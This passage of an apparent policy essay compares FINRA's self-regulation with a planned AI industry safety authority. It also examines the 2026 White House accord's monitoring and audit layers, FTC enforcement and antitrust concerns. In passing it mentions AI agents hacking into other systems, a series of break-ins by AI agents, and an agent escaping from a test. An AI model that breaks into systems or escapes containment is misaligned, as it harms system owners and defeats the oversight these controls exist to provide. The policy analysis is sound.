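FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation funded by its member firms, but it operates under federal securities law, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The AI companies also plan a private organisation, but without FINRA's legal powers, at least for now.

| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join | Undecided; no law would require it |
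| Rules | The SEC must approve most changes, after public comment | No government oversight planned |
| Checking | FINRA's own staff examine firms | Would set qualifications for outside auditors; might also test models |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, and bars from the industry | Not announced |
| Appeals | To a FINRA council, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not announced |
| Exemptions | Written application and written decision, normally public | Not announced |

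Compulsory membership gives FINRA more power over firms than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had. A brokerage that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, so it will accept a large fine to stay. In the compliance condition, the law raises the sanction, S, from the value of club membership to the value of the whole business. If OpenAI left the planned authority, it would lose some credibility but could keep selling ChatGPT.

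FINRA's procedure for exemptions is also more demanding than most in the earlier cases. A firm that wants relief must apply in writing, identify the rule and give detailed reasons. FINRA's staff must answer in writing, and the firm can appeal to a council of industry and public members. The application and the decision become public unless the firm shows good cause for keeping them secret. FINRA can excuse firms only from rules that provide for exemptions. If it keeps granting the same exemption, it cannot revise the rule alone, because the SEC has a say.

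The SEC's supervision also limits FINRA's power over its members. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private organisation would be using government power without government control. An AI authority without legal powers would avoid this problem only because it could not close anyone's business.

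Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious frauds. A committee of its own board concluded in 2009 that its examiners had overlooked several chances to investigate Allen Stanford, a financier who cheated investors out of billions of dollars.

The AI authority's small membership would also make enforcement harder. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one with little effect on its own budget or on the stock market. The AI authority would start with three companies, which would pay most of its costs. It could not easily punish Google if that meant losing a third of its founders. INPO, the nuclear utilities' inspectorate, also had few members and no power to fine them, but it was backed by a federal regulator.

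### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia signed even though their chief executives had opposed the earlier plan for a regulator. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

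The accord has four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as layers of control. A company that trains and deploys the most advanced models should:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds;
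- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing, in which managers keep the books, internal auditors check them, an accounting firm checks them again, and directors read the results. But financial auditors compare the books with detailed accounting standards. The accord calls for "robust" controls and has the auditor assess whether they are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a modest system could pass, as in the chemical industry's audits.

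No company needs a waiver from the accord, because each writes its own controls. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually provide the shared standards that the accord lacks. The accord meetings and the planned authority would then be doing similar work with different members.

*Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, counts 308 words in the accord and notes that it names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. The article also says that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports more cautiously that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to. Even if the newsletter is right, the accord could still help by making it awkward for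 a company to stop these practices.

The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials from the president's AI task force met the six companies. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

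These dates improve the accord, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must finish the standards the auditor will use, which is a little odd but could help if the auditor gets to criticise the drafts. The reported milestones do not include publishing the auditor's findings, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

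The president said he would put about ten people in charge of overseeing the enterprise. On 4 October he announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and that it answers to the president. Its first task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, so the officials following up on the companies' safety promises also have a reason not to slow the companies down.

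OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with eight other AI companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Dumfries House Principles are another such joint text.

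### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken pledge?

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it may also have a little legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that because the companies made their promises publicly, the agency can punish them for breaking their word. The institute, a libertarian research group, likes this arrangement because it leaves companies free to choose their methods and their auditors.

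The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. A company does not deceive anyone merely by failing to do what it sincerely promised. But if it keeps telling customers that it follows the accord after it has stopped, it is making a false claim about its current conduct.

The FTC has used this power to enforce a voluntary code before. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One of the charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the advertising industry's own code of conduct.

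Much of the accord would be difficult to use in this way, because the FTC would have to show that a company's controls were not "robust", and the company could find experts to say that they were. The milestones are easier to use, since a company would be in obvious trouble if it falsely claimed to have an outside auditor or advertised a clean audit after receiving a bad one. The promise about the board committee is weaker, because a company can honestly aim for a date and still miss it. A company's legal risk depends on the verbs in its promises, as with "should" and "shall" in the refinery fatigue standard.

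A developer that breaks a safety promise for the first time might face only legal fees and embarrassment, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It normally obtains an order forbidding further deception, and can then seek fines if the company breaks the order. Google had to pay a fine in 2012 because it was already under such an order.

The FTC may also be reluctant to bring a case. Ferguson helps lead the task force implementing the accord, and the president has praised the companies for policing themselves. However, Ferguson has opened an investigation of several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm expects the agency to demand documents and make executives testify. The investigation, which followed a series of break-ins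 by AI agents, began before the accord and so does not test its promises, but the FTC could learn a good deal about how the companies' controls work.

### Doubts about self-policing

Several critics thought the accord relied too much on the companies' good intentions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that the recent hacking incidents would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster".

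In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. They proposed a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of serious incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). They also wanted developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent supervision. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and attributed the recent incidents mostly to engineering mistakes.

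Most safety standards are meant to prevent engineering problems, such as the valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island, so LeCun's explanation does not weaken the case for a containment standard.

The three companies planning the authority can fairly reply that they asked for government involvement first. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on Washington to set formal safety standards and create a regulator, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A private body could also start work sooner than Congress. Still, *Incumbent Advantage* rightly notes that the accord requires less than the companies had publicly demanded that same month. For example, Amodei had offered outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, but the accord requires only an independent assessment.

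Zuckerberg objects to joint standards for the opposite reason. He thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, with no public or private body overseeing the industry. The accord starts from much the same principle, which may be why he could sign it. He called it a significant step and said it should give people more confidence in each company's technology.

### Safety agreement or cartel?

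Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who was writing them. Cohere later signed the Paris call, so it does not oppose joint commitments in general. It also competes with the companies he criticised and would benefit if they slowed down and it did not.

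The concern is still reasonable, because compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If the authority's tests and audits cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $200 million. The planned authority could spare small companies by covering only the most capable models, but its founders would help set the capability threshold and could later lower it.

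Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered such criticism by pointing to the danger of companies racing each other. He told a conference in September that it was "great for our industry" to coordinate and allow enough time to develop AI safely. An agreement would reduce the risk of a company being overtaken by its rivals, a risk Anthropic had cited when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Antitrust law is also meant to prevent agreements to slow down, since customers usually lose when competitors agree to produce less. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC Chair Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies wanted rules to keep rivals out. Law360's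 *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* says he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse.

Officials from both parties thought ordinary safety work did not need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs it under Trump, also thought existing law was sufficient and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. He cited a 2014 policy statement in which the government told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

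The 2014 statement covers some of the planned authority's work well. A description of how an AI agent escaped from a test is technical information of the kind companies already share about computer viruses. An agreement that nobody will release a stronger model before June differs because it restricts what customers can buy. The statement does not necessarily protect agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which the companies most wanted to discuss.

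Sanctions also carry legal risk. If the authority told its members to stop buying from a developer that failed an audit, or persuaded cloud companies to drop it, the developer could sue over a boycott by its competitors. Courts have largely protected the stock market's self-regulation from such claims because the SEC supervises it. AI companies that went ahead without government oversight would give up the best argument for that protection. They could instead publish each audit result and let customers decide separately whether to buy, much as each browser maker decides whether to trust a certificate authority.

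The companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan and state whether it would sue. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI abilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or need special protection.
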